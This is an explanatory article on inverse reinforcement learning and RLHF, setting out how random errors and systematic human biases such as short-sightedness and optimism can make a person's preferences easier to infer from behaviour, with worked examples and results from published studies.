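# How systematic human errors can make preferences easier to infer

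## How preferences are inferred from behaviour and what optimal behaviour hides

Preference inference means working out what people want by watching what they do. Economists use it to study consumers' choices, and machine learning researchers use it so that a robot or program can pursue goals that nobody has managed to write down. Both need a model of how preferences lead to actions, and they usually assume that people choose well apart from occasional mistakes. Real people also make systematic errors, such as grabbing the nearer reward or overestimating their luck. Under some conditions these errors make preferences easier to infer, because flawless choices reveal less about preferences than one might expect.

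A café sells three dishes, A, B and C, and a customer orders A every day. An observer who assumes the customer is a perfect chooser learns that A is the favourite, but not whether the customer prefers B or C. The orders would be the same whether the dishes were worth 10, 9 and 0 to the customer or 10, 0 and 9. Seeing more orders of A would not help. This gap makes no difference while A is available, but if the kitchen runs out, a friend ordering for the customer has to guess between B and C.

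### From rewards to behaviour and back

Most behaviour is a sequence of choices, and the standard model of it is the Markov decision process. This consists of the situations a person can be in (states), the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and a reward function, which describes the person's preferences by giving a value to each outcome or action. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy specifies which action the person takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The café example is a simple case with one state and three actions.

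The long-run value of taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of carrying on as well as possible:

Q(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × (highest Q available in s′) ]

A perfect chooser takes the action with the highest Q in every state, but other people turn rewards into actions differently. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) use "planner" for any process that turns a reward function into a policy, such as perfect or short-sighted choice.

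Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour the learner observes, behaves optimally. Economists use a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that the two fields have converged on similar equations. The largest published application they know of estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

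A single best guess at the reward function is often misleading, because several quite different ones fit. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a four-state example in which a high reward at any one of three states would explain the same policy. They therefore compute a probability for every candidate reward function:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

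The last term is the prior, what the learner believed before watching. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of the behaviour if that reward function were the true one, which depends on the assumed planner. The result is the posterior. For the café customer, a learner who assumes perfect choice gives "A again" a likelihood of 1 under every reward function that ranks A highest. The posterior odds that the customer prefers B to C therefore equal the prior odds.

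### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that does not

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would be enough to determine it under the assumptions made. Optimal behaviour alone is never enough. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the extreme example of a reward function that is the same everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal.

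Some of the ambiguity is harmless because it concerns only the zero and unit of the reward scale. Adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, changes no decision. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3 turns them into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which lead to the same decisions.

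A less obvious change is potential shaping. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state, and add to the reward for each move the discounted potential of the state it leads to, minus the potential of the state it leaves:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping never alters which policies are optimal. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies in every environment. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it doesn't change how the actions compare. An arbitrary bonus can change this comparison. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a program learning to ride a bicycle that rode in circles because it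 earned a bonus for heading towards its goal and received no penalty for heading away.

For example, a person might move between a house and a garden, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In the first version of this person's preferences, each step spent staying in the garden is worth 2 and everything else is worth 0. The second version applies shaping to the first, with a potential of 0 for the house and 6 for the garden.

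| Move | Reward, first version | Reward, second version | Long-run value, first | Long-run value, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the house, stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| In the house, go out | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| In the garden, stay | 2 | −1 | 4 | −2 |
| In the garden, go in | 0 | −6 | 1 | −5 |

In both versions the best plan is to go out and stay out, and the better action beats the worse by 1 in the house and by 3 in the garden. But in the first version the person enjoys the garden, while in the second they enjoy stepping outside, mildly dislike being in the garden and hate coming back in.

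Not knowing whether the customer prefers B or C is a different kind of ignorance, because neither a change of units nor shaping can turn "B over C" into "C over B". A friend choosing between the two for the customer would order the wrong lunch if they had the ranking backwards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, outside the trivial case of one state and two actions, there are always reward functions that agree on every optimal action but disagree on how the remaining policies rank. In a few cases, optimal behaviour does reveal the full order. For example, if the customer treats A and B as exactly tied for best, C must come last.

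### Why copying the best action is not enough

A learner that will face only the demonstrator's situation and options can copy the demonstrator's policy without inferring preferences. But even a small change, such as more noise in how actions turn out, is likely to change which policy is best. For this reason, Arora and Doshi, in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), regard a reward function as easier to carry over to a new setting than a policy. Economists have met the same problem in forecasting. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past behaviour doesn't show how drivers would respond to a lower rate. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences under the old tax and then computed what the same drivers would do under new ones.

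The learner may also have different options from the person it watches. If someone on foot always uses the nearest shop, their behaviour reveals little about how they rank the others, but a delivery robot with a faster route to four of those shops needs information about that ranking.

Amin and Singh describe a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent would take the same path whether only x is rewarding or another square, y, is also rewarding but less so. Moving the walls reveals that y has value, and a further rearrangement shows the agent choosing y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. In their simulations on 10-by-10 grids, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. For the best method that observed only one maze, the largest error in any square's estimated value was still more than 5.

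One way to solve the café problem is to take A off the menu and see whether the customer chooses B or C, which is enough to rank them. Often the observer cannot remove A, and then the customer chooses B or C only by mistake.

Potential shaping also matters when circumstances change. Suppose the learner plans further ahead than the house-and-garden person and uses γ = 0.9. With the first reward function it still goes out and stays out. With the second it stays in the house, and leaves the garden if it starts there. The two reward functions were indistinguishable at γ = 0.5 but now lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that in any environment where actions affect what happens next, no standard model of behaviour can guarantee good results after even a slight change of discount factor. They prove the same for a change in how actions lead to new states. These are worst-case results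 over every mathematically possible reward function, and a sensible prior would give little weight to one that heavily penalises coming indoors. Still, the limit applies to noisy choosers as much as to perfect ones, so noise in people's choices cannot remove it.

### Random error and systematic bias

A random error is a slip with no pattern beyond its probability. The usual model is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

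P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / sum over all actions a′ of exp(β Q(s, a′))

The rationality parameter β controls how often the person makes errors. At β = 0 the person chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows towards infinity the choices become perfect. If A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0 and β is 1, the customer orders A about 70.5 per cent of the time, B 26 per cent and C 3.5 per cent. This assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and much of what an observer can learn from errors depends on that assumption.

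A systematic bias is a departure from optimal choice that follows a pattern, so biased behaviour can be perfectly predictable. A short-sighted person, for example, repeatedly passes up a large later reward for a small early one, and averaging over many choices doesn't remove the tendency. Chan and colleagues represent biases by altering one part of the equation for Q. A smaller γ produces short-sightedness, and inflated probabilities of good outcomes produce optimism.

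### Measuring how much behaviour reveals

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that an inference gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. Suppose the observer knows that A is worth 3, and thinks it equally likely that B is worth 2 and C is worth 0 or that B is worth 0 and C is worth 2. Before any observation, the log loss is −log₂(0.5), or 1 bit. If the customer is a perfect chooser, the log loss stays at 1 bit however many choices the observer sees.

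Now suppose the customer is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and the observer knows this. Seeing one order of B raises the observer's probability that B is the second favourite from 0.5 to 0.88. The log loss then falls from 1 bit to 0.18 bits if B is second, but rises to 3.07 bits if C is. An order of A leaves the probability unchanged. Averaged over all possible orders, a single observation reduces the expected log loss from 1 bit to 0.86 bits.

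The difference, 0.14 bits, is the mutual information between one order and the reward function, which is how much seeing the order reduces the observer's uncertainty on average. An observer who saw enough orders to know the customer's whole policy would gain the full bit, but would gain nothing from knowing the perfect chooser's policy. Chan and colleagues prove that this gap can be made arbitrarily large. The calculation assumes that the observer has the right planner. With the wrong one, the observer can be repeatedly confident and wrong, and the average log loss can rise above 1 bit, the loss for an observer who has seen no orders.

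### The main positions

Chan and colleagues argue that a learner can infer more about what a person wants from behaviour with random errors or any of several systematic biases than from perfect behaviour, provided it models them correctly. A related argument is that choices made under uncertainty reveal trade-offs between outcomes that choices between certain outcomes do not. But the simulations by Chan and colleagues also show that a learner that treats a biased person as merely error-prone can do worse than one that ignores the behaviour and keeps its prior. Skalse and Abate find that even mild mistakes about a person's discount factor, or about how the environment works, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. A more radical objection is that behaviour alone cannot separate the planner from the reward function, since a different pairing of the two can yield the same policy.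 Some researchers accept this objection and try to learn biases and preferences together, using added assumptions or other kinds of data. An advantage shown with simulated people, whose biases the experimenters chose, also may not hold for real people.

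## The case that random errors reveal strength of preference

Suppose the café customer is Boltzmann-rational and, over several hundred visits, orders A 70 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 10 per cent. A is the favourite, so the other 30 per cent of orders are mistakes. If people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, C must be worse than B, and we can infer how much worse from how often the customer orders each.

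To recover the values, the observer runs the Boltzmann formula backwards. Dividing the probability of one option by that of another and taking the natural logarithm leaves only the difference in value, multiplied by β:

ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = β × [ Q(A) − Q(B) ]

If β is 1, A is worth ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 more than B, and B is worth ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 more than C. If β is 2, the same shares imply gaps half as large. An observer who doesn't know β therefore knows only that the first gap is 1.8 times the second. That is enough for many purposes, since the unit of the reward scale is arbitrary.

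The observer can also test the formula. It implies that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on the rest of the menu, so when the kitchen runs out of A, the customer should order B twice as often as C.

### A proof with two actions

Chan and colleagues use the same inversion to prove that a noisy chooser can be far more informative than a perfect one. A person chooses between an action worth θ and an action worth 0. The learner knows that θ is a whole number from 1 to N and considers each equally likely. A perfect chooser takes the first action every time, whatever θ is, so the behaviour carries no information about it. A Boltzmann-rational person takes the first action with probability

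P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ))

At β = 1, this probability is 73 per cent if θ is 1, 88 per cent if θ is 2 and 95 per cent if θ is 3. Every value of θ gives a different probability, so a learner who knows the person's policy and β can work out θ exactly. If N is 8, the learner starts with 3 bits of uncertainty about θ. Knowing the noisy policy removes all 3 bits, while knowing the perfect policy removes none. This difference grows without limit as N increases.

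The learner must know β here. Two actions give only one gap, so the learner can't use a ratio of gaps instead. A person with β = 1 and θ = 4 behaves exactly like a person with β = 2 and θ = 2.

In this example the first action is better whatever θ is, so a learner facing the same choice has no use for the extra information. So Chan and colleagues construct another case, where the learner needs to know θ because its actions have different effects from the demonstrator's. This case has a good place, worth θ on each arrival, and a poor place. In the demonstrator's world, the first action always leads to the good place, while the second always leads to the poor place and carries a penalty of 1. A perfect chooser always takes the first action, so its behaviour again reveals nothing about θ.

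In the learner's world, the first action leads to the poor place at no cost. The second is now a gamble. It reaches the good place with probability 2/(2i + 1) and otherwise costs 1, where i is a whole number that sets the odds. The average payoff of the gamble is

(2θ − 2i + 1) / (2i + 1)

which is positive exactly when θ is at least i. If i is 3, for example, the chance of success is 2 in 7, and the gamble is worth taking only if θ is 3 or more. To choose well for every i from 1 to N, the learner must know θ exactly. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's policy reveals it, and a perfect demonstrator's does not.

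This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's worst-case result on transfer, because that result allows every possible reward function, whereas Chan and colleagues' learner already knows the form of the reward function and has to infer only one number. Noise therefore helps with transfer when the learner has good prior knowledge of what kinds of thing the person might value.

### Why mistakes might track value

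The Boltzmann formula describes errors but doesn't explain why worse ones should be rarer. Economists have an explanation based on limited information. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) describes a choice among four QR codes, each a grid of 441 squares. The codes have 229, 242, 232 and 248 black squares, and the chooser receives one euro for each black square in the code they pick.

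With no time to look, the chooser picks whichever code catches their eye, so the choice reveals nothing about whether they like money. With unlimited time, the chooser counts the squares and always takes the code with 248. That reveals which code is best but not by how much, because the choice would be the same whether the next-best code were worth 6 euros less or 60.

With a few seconds, the chooser might look at four random squares from each code, pick the code with more black squares in the sample and toss a coin for ties. They would then choose a code with 248 black squares over one with 242 about 51.5 per cent of the time, and over one with 229 about 55 per cent of the time. The sample is misleading less often when the codes differ more, so the person makes fewer mistakes when their preference is stronger.

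Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues model such choices with a version of the Boltzmann formula in which β rises with the time available. They also allow for an initial bias, such as a habit of picking the familiar option. An observer can remove the bias by comparing the odds before and after the person has time to think. If someone picks A over B 60 per cent of the time on a snap judgement and 80 per cent after a few seconds, the logarithm of the odds rises from 0.41 to 1.39. The preference accounts for the increase of 0.98. An observer who saw only the later choices would count the habit as part of the preference.

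This method recovers values up to the choice of zero and unit. It assumes that if the evidence for A over B is stronger than the evidence for C over D after two seconds, it will still be stronger after ten, and an experimenter can test this assumption. But the method needs choices made under controlled time limits, which ordinary records of behaviour rarely include.

### How many choices it takes

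In Chan and colleagues' proofs, the learner knows the person's exact choice probabilities. A real learner has to estimate them by counting, and errors are very rare when the options differ greatly in value. At β = 1, a person choosing between an option worth 5 and one worth nothing makes about 6.7 errors in 1,000 choices. If the better option is worth 6, they make about 2.5. Telling these two cases apart with a 5 per cent risk of mistaking either one for the other takes about 2,600 choices. Telling a value of 1 from a value of 2 takes about 70, and telling 9 from 10 takes about 140,000.

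Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, describe the same exponential growth in the number of human comparisons needed to train language models. When one response nearly always wins, even a large change in its value barely alters its probability of winning, so a tiny error in the estimated probability becomes a large error in the estimated value. Their algorithm avoids this by periodically switching to better responses to compare against, which keeps the comparisons close. But it is designed to find good responses, which doesn't require measuring how much better they are than terrible ones.

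Too much noise also destroys information, and at β = 0 none is left. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that when β is small, the number of choices needed to tell which of two options is better grows in proportion to 1/(β²δ²), where δ is the difference in value. For a difference of 1 and a 5 per cent risk of error, about 10 choices are enough at β = 1, but about 1,100 are needed at β = 0.1.

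Measuring the size of a difference in value is harder than finding its direction. The precision depends on the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity. For a single choice it equals β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. The table shows roughly how many choices an observer who knows β needs to estimate a difference of 1 with a standard error of 0.1.

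| β | How often the person errs | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 40,000 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 8.3% | 230 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 600 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 |

In this example, an observer learns most from a person who errs about one time in twelve, and Chan and colleagues also found an intermediate β most informative in their simulations. An observer usually can't change how error-prone someone is, but may be able to change the options. For a person with a given β, the most informative choices are between options they value almost equally. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies this idea to language models by favouring comparisons whose outcome is not close to certain.

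### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models rely on the same principle in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. The developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score, to predict these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of first − score of second)))

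This is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, with β absorbed into the scores. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Most also penalise it for drifting far from its earlier behaviour, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method.

If annotators compare every pair of responses, perfect choices would give the full ranking without any noise. The ranking is also enough for picking a good response. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that the same upper limit on improvement applies whether annotators are perfect or follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Noise helps in this setting only when the learner needs to know how much better one response is than another.

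A developer needs to know how strong preferences are when improving some answers makes others worse. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which one model corrects a dangerous medical answer and another slightly improves two harmless ones. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first does far more good. The paper proves that no method can always find the best model from data that show only which response in each pair is better.

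Noisy choices can overcome this limit if they follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that a perfectly consistent vote looks the same whether the voter cares deeply or is breaking a tie. Many noisy comparisons by the same person would reveal the difference. But in practice, developers pool a few comparisons from each of many people. If 70 per cent of the votes favour a response, all the annotators may be slightly unsure, or 70 per cent of them may be certain that it is better and the rest certain that it is worse. The fitted difference in score is 0.85 in both cases.

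Gölz and colleagues prove that this confusion can cause a large loss of value when each person gives only one comparison. With values between 0 and 1 and β = 10, every method has some population for which it achieves only about a fifth of the best possible average value. The guaranteed worst-case loss grows roughly in proportion to β, so it is larger when people make fewer errors.

### When annotators never disagree

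If one response wins 9 comparisons out of 10, the fitted difference in score is 2.2. If it wins 99 out of 100, the difference is 4.6. If it wins every time, no finite difference fits best, because a larger one always makes the data more probable. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that datasets often contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, which looks the same as unanimous agreement.

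The problem is especially clear in direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that the best fit to such data gives the losing response a probability of zero. The usual penalty for drifting from the earlier model slows the approach to this solution but doesn't prevent it. A reward model can do better by pooling similar comparisons, so that disagreement about one pair limits the estimated difference for another. This works only if the comparisons that the network treats as similar really are similar.

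Near-unanimity also makes predictions sensitive to small differences in the estimated probabilities. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) considers two models fitted to the same data. One predicts that response X beats Y 98.01 per cent of the time, and the other predicts 99.99 per cent. Both predict that Y beats Z 2 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first model must predict that X beats Z 50 per cent of the time, and the second more than 99 per cent.

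### Whether error rates measure importance

Whitfill and Slocum also question whether choice shares measure strength of preference. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry formula treats these improvements as equally large, because people rarely get either comparison wrong. But people can get a comparison right nearly every time because the difference is easy to notice, even if it matters little.

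As an alternative, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better response, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. The first model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of answer it was tested on, and the annotators spent no real money. Even so, the estimates based on choices left out much of what people reported about the strength of their preferences.

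The opposite mistake is to treat an important difference as small because people struggle to see it. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both produce choices near 50–50. If every comparison were equally hard to judge, the difficulty would only rescale the inferred values, but uneven difficulty can put them in the wrong order.

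In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and people find B and C by far the easiest pair to tell apart. They might choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent and B over C 88 per cent. People choose the more valuable option most of the time in every pair, yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A, because B's large win over C raises B's score.

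More data would not correct this ranking. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, training converges on the closest set of probabilities that follows it. In the paper's simulations with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the formula held and 6.6 when it did not.

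Xing finds signs of the same problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. The votes contain cyclic patterns too large to be due to chance, and no single set of scores can reproduce them. Uneven attention would explain these patterns, but so would a mixture of voters with different tastes.

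## The case that systematic biases can reveal more than rational behaviour

Random errors reveal values because people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. A systematic bias can produce the same mistake every time, in which case an observer can't learn what the person values from how often it happens. The observer may still learn from which mistake the person makes, because that can depend on what the person wants.

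*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit of exercise, which arrives one step later, has a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0. The person discounts hyperbolically, so a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Before joining, they value the plan to join and exercise at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they prefer it to going home. Once they have joined, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Someone who doesn't foresee this change of mind, whom Skalse and Abate call naïve, buys a membership and never uses it.

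Someone with a constant discount factor would never buy a membership and then leave it unused, so the wasted membership is informative. Suppose an observer knows both costs but thinks the benefit is equally likely to be 20, 25, 30 or 35.

| Value of the benefit | Perfect planner, no discounting | Naïve hyperbolic discounter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Joins and exercises | Goes home |
| 25 | Joins and exercises | Goes home |
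| 30 | Joins and exercises | Joins, then goes home |
| 35 | Joins and exercises | Joins and exercises |

The perfect planner does the same thing in all four cases, so the observer learns nothing. The naïve person does one of three things, so the observer learns an average of 1.5 bits out of a possible 2. A hyperbolic discounter who foresees the change of mind joins only if the benefit is worth 35, so the observer learns an average of 0.81 bits.

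The result depends on what the observer is unsure about. If the benefit were equally likely to be worth 10, 15, 20 or 25, the naïve person would go home every time and reveal nothing, while the perfect planner would exercise only when it was worth 20 or 25 and so reveal 1 bit.

In general, a bias helps when it makes behaviour vary more with the reward function. If each reward function leads to a single policy, the mutual information between the two is

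I(reward; policy) = − sum over policies π of P(π) × log₂ P(π)

where P(π) is how likely the observer thinks policy π is before watching. The sum is zero if every candidate reward function produces the same policy, and largest if each produces a different one. Variation for unrelated reasons, such as the person's mood, doesn't help.

### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan and colleagues tested eight departures from perfect planning to see which of them have this effect. A program can work out a perfect planner's behaviour by starting with a guess at the long-run value V of every state and repeatedly applying the Bellman update until the values settle:

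new V(s) = highest, over actions a, of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Each bias changes one part of this equation.

Short-sightedness changes how the person discounts future rewards. In one version, the person has a lower discount factor γ. A reward of 10 that is five steps away is worth 9.5 now at γ = 0.99 but only 0.78 at γ = 0.6, so the person with the lower γ would rather have 1 immediately. In the other version, the program applies the update only h times, so the person gives full weight to rewards within h steps and none to later ones.

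**Optimism** changes the probabilities. The person inflates the chance of each outcome according to how good it is:

believed P(s′) ∝ P(s′) × exp( ω × [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] )

If an outcome worth 3 has a 20 per cent chance and the alternative is worth nothing, someone with ω = 1 believes the chance is 83 per cent. A negative ω produces pessimism.

**The illusion of control** also changes the probabilities, but without regard to how good the outcomes are:

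believed P(s′) = P(s′)ⁿ / sum over all next states s″ of P(s″)ⁿ

When n is above 1, the person overestimates how reliably their actions work. At n = 2, for example, an 80 per cent chance of success seems like 94 per cent. When n is below 1, they think their actions matter less than they actually do.

**Loss aversion** changes the rewards. Chan and colleagues base their version on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people perceive gains and losses. The person values a gain of r at log(1 + r) and a loss of r at −c × log(1 + r). At c = 2, a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases. The logarithm also means that doubling a gain less than doubles its appeal.

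Boltzmann-rational choice replaces the highest value in the update with an average weighted towards better actions. Hyperbolic discounting divides the sum of the present reward and the future value by 1 + kV(s′), where k sets the strength of the bias. The last of the eight, which Chan and colleagues call "extremal", describes people who judge an experience by its best moment and neglect how long it lasts.

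The scheme covers many biases, but it best suits those that distort how a person looks ahead. Sticking with something because of what one has already invested in it depends on the past, so this bias would fit only if the description of each state included that history.

### A bias that reveals everything

Chan and colleagues prove that a biased person can, in principle, reveal everything about a reward function when a perfect planner reveals nothing. For example, a world might have three states and two actions, one of which always gives a reward of θ while the other gives none. The observer knows that θ is a whole number from 1 to 8. A perfect planner takes the rewarded action whatever the value of θ, so its choices reveal nothing about it. But with two actions to choose from in each of three states, there are 2³ = 8 deterministic policies. If a biased person followed a different policy for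 each value of θ, an observer who knew which policy went with which value could identify θ.

If the policies are numbered from 1 to 8 and a biased person follows policy number θ, an observer who knows the numbering can read θ from the behaviour and gains all 3 bits. The same construction works for any number of states and actions. With S states and A actions there are only A^S deterministic policies, so deterministic behaviour can reveal at most S × log₂A bits, and this construction reaches that limit.

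This person's behaviour is a code for θ. If policy 5 never takes the rewarded action, someone with θ = 5 never takes it either, however much they would gain. Chan and colleagues call this kind of irrationality contrived. Their proof shows that getting the most reward and revealing the most about that reward are different goals, so perfect planners need not be the best people to learn from. It doesn't show that any bias found in real people has this advantage.

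### Tests in random environments

Chan and colleagues tested the eight biases on simulated people because researchers can't assign biases to volunteers, and would have to work out volunteers' true preferences before they could check an inference against them. They generated 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action in each state led to one of two next states, with random probabilities. Three states gave a reward when the simulated person left them. Each of these rewards could take one of four values, which made 64 possible reward functions.

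The learner knew the type and strength of a simulated person's bias. It watched the person for 3, 15 or 30 steps, then calculated the exact posterior probability of each of the 64 possibilities. Given enough data, every type of bias except loss aversion led to a lower log loss than perfect planning at one or more strengths. The advantage was largest after 30 steps. Optimism with ω = 3.16 did best, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 10. Chan and colleagues had expected perfect planners to be the most informative.

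The name "illusion of control" is misleading for the setting that did so well. At n = 0.1, someone whose action has an 80 per cent chance of working underestimates their control, believing the chance is about 53 per cent.

Optimism may make preferences easier to infer because it makes behaviour depend on the size of the stakes. Suppose someone can take a sure reward of 1 or gamble on a 20 per cent chance of 3. The gamble is worth 0.6 on average, so a perfect planner refuses it, and would still refuse if both rewards were a fifth as large. An optimist with ω = 1 thinks they have an 83 per cent chance of winning and takes the gamble. With rewards of 0.2 and 0.6, the same optimist puts the chance at 31 per cent, values the gamble at 0.19 and takes the sure 0.2. Unlike the perfect planner's choice, the optimist's therefore reveals something about the scale of the rewards.

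In this model, by contrast, a loss-averse person behaves exactly like a perfect planner with a different reward function. Loss aversion transforms the 64 reward functions into another 64, and there is no general reason why perfect planning should produce more varied behaviour for these than for the originals.

Chan and colleagues gave the biased planners one advantage by picking the strength of each bias that had worked best and comparing it with a single perfect planner. Chance is unlikely to explain the differences, since the statistical test used roughly 800,000 data points. But many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. For example, a completely short-sighted person cares only about the next reward. In these environments, that reward is the same whichever action they take, so their choices carry no information about their preferences. The experiment shows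 that most of these biases are more informative than perfect planning at some strengths, but it doesn't show that people's biases have those strengths.

### A small reward nearby

Random environments make it hard to see why a particular bias helps, so Chan and colleagues also used a grid of 25 squares. Some squares are ice, some are holes and two contain rewards. Each reward is worth a whole number from 0 to 4, which gives 25 possible reward functions, and falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10. Because the ice is slippery, the person moves in the direction they choose 80 per cent of the time and slips to one side otherwise. The results were similar to those in the random environments.

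In one example, the larger reward is worth 4 and is far away, behind a hole. The smaller one is nearby and worth either 1 or 0. A perfect planner walks around the hole to the larger reward either way, so an observer can't tell whether the smaller one has any value to them. A short-sighted person who looks five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so an observer who sees them make this mistake can tell that they value the smaller reward.

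Short-sightedness also hides information. If the larger reward is too far away for the person to consider, they will act the same whether it is worth 2 or 4. An observer who already knew the value of the smaller reward would learn more about the larger one by watching the perfect planner. Watching the short-sighted person start from other squares could help, because the larger reward would be within five steps of some of those squares.

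Optimism has a similar effect near a hole. The perfect planner moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimist with ω = 3.16 underestimates the danger and heads for the larger reward, going up if the rewards are worth 4 and 1 and down if they are worth 1 and 4.

### A driver merging between two cars

Chan and colleagues then simulated a driver who wants to merge into the right-hand lane. Two cars are already in that lane, both travelling at a speed of 0.8, and the driver wants to travel at 1.2. The driver also wants to stay near the middle of a lane and avoid a collision. The observer knows how much these other goals matter to the driver but not how much speed does, which has four possible weights: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.

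The driver plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. With a horizon of 7 steps, the driver merges between the two cars however much they care about speed. With a horizon of 3 or 5, the driver goes off the road to overtake the car in front if they care enough about speed, and otherwise merges.

| Planning horizon | Log loss (natural logarithms) | Information gained (bits) | Similarity of recovered weights to true ones | Return from recovered weights |
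|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.81 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.01 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Before any observation, the log loss is ln 4 (about 1.386), so the observer learns almost nothing from watching the driver with the 7-step horizon. The other two results are close to what we would see if each weight simply led to either overtaking or merging. If two of the four weights lead to overtaking and two to merging, the observer is left with two equally likely weights and a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If only one weight leads to overtaking, the observer identifies it a quarter of the time and is otherwise left with three equally likely weights, for an average log loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.824. The 3-step horizon therefore seems to divide the weights two and two, and the 5-step horizon three and one.

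These figures depend on an artificial assumption about what the observer can see. The simulated driver has no randomness, so each weight produces one trajectory. An observer who could measure trajectories perfectly might use tiny differences to distinguish all four weights, even with a 7-step horizon. To avoid this, Chan and colleagues added what they call a "fake" observation model. It treats a trajectory as more probable under a given weight when its speed, lane position and other features are closer to those of the trajectory that weight would produce. If the model had blurred small differences less, the observer might have learned more from the 7-step driver. The test does show that short-sightedness makes the differences between drivers larger and therefore easier to see.

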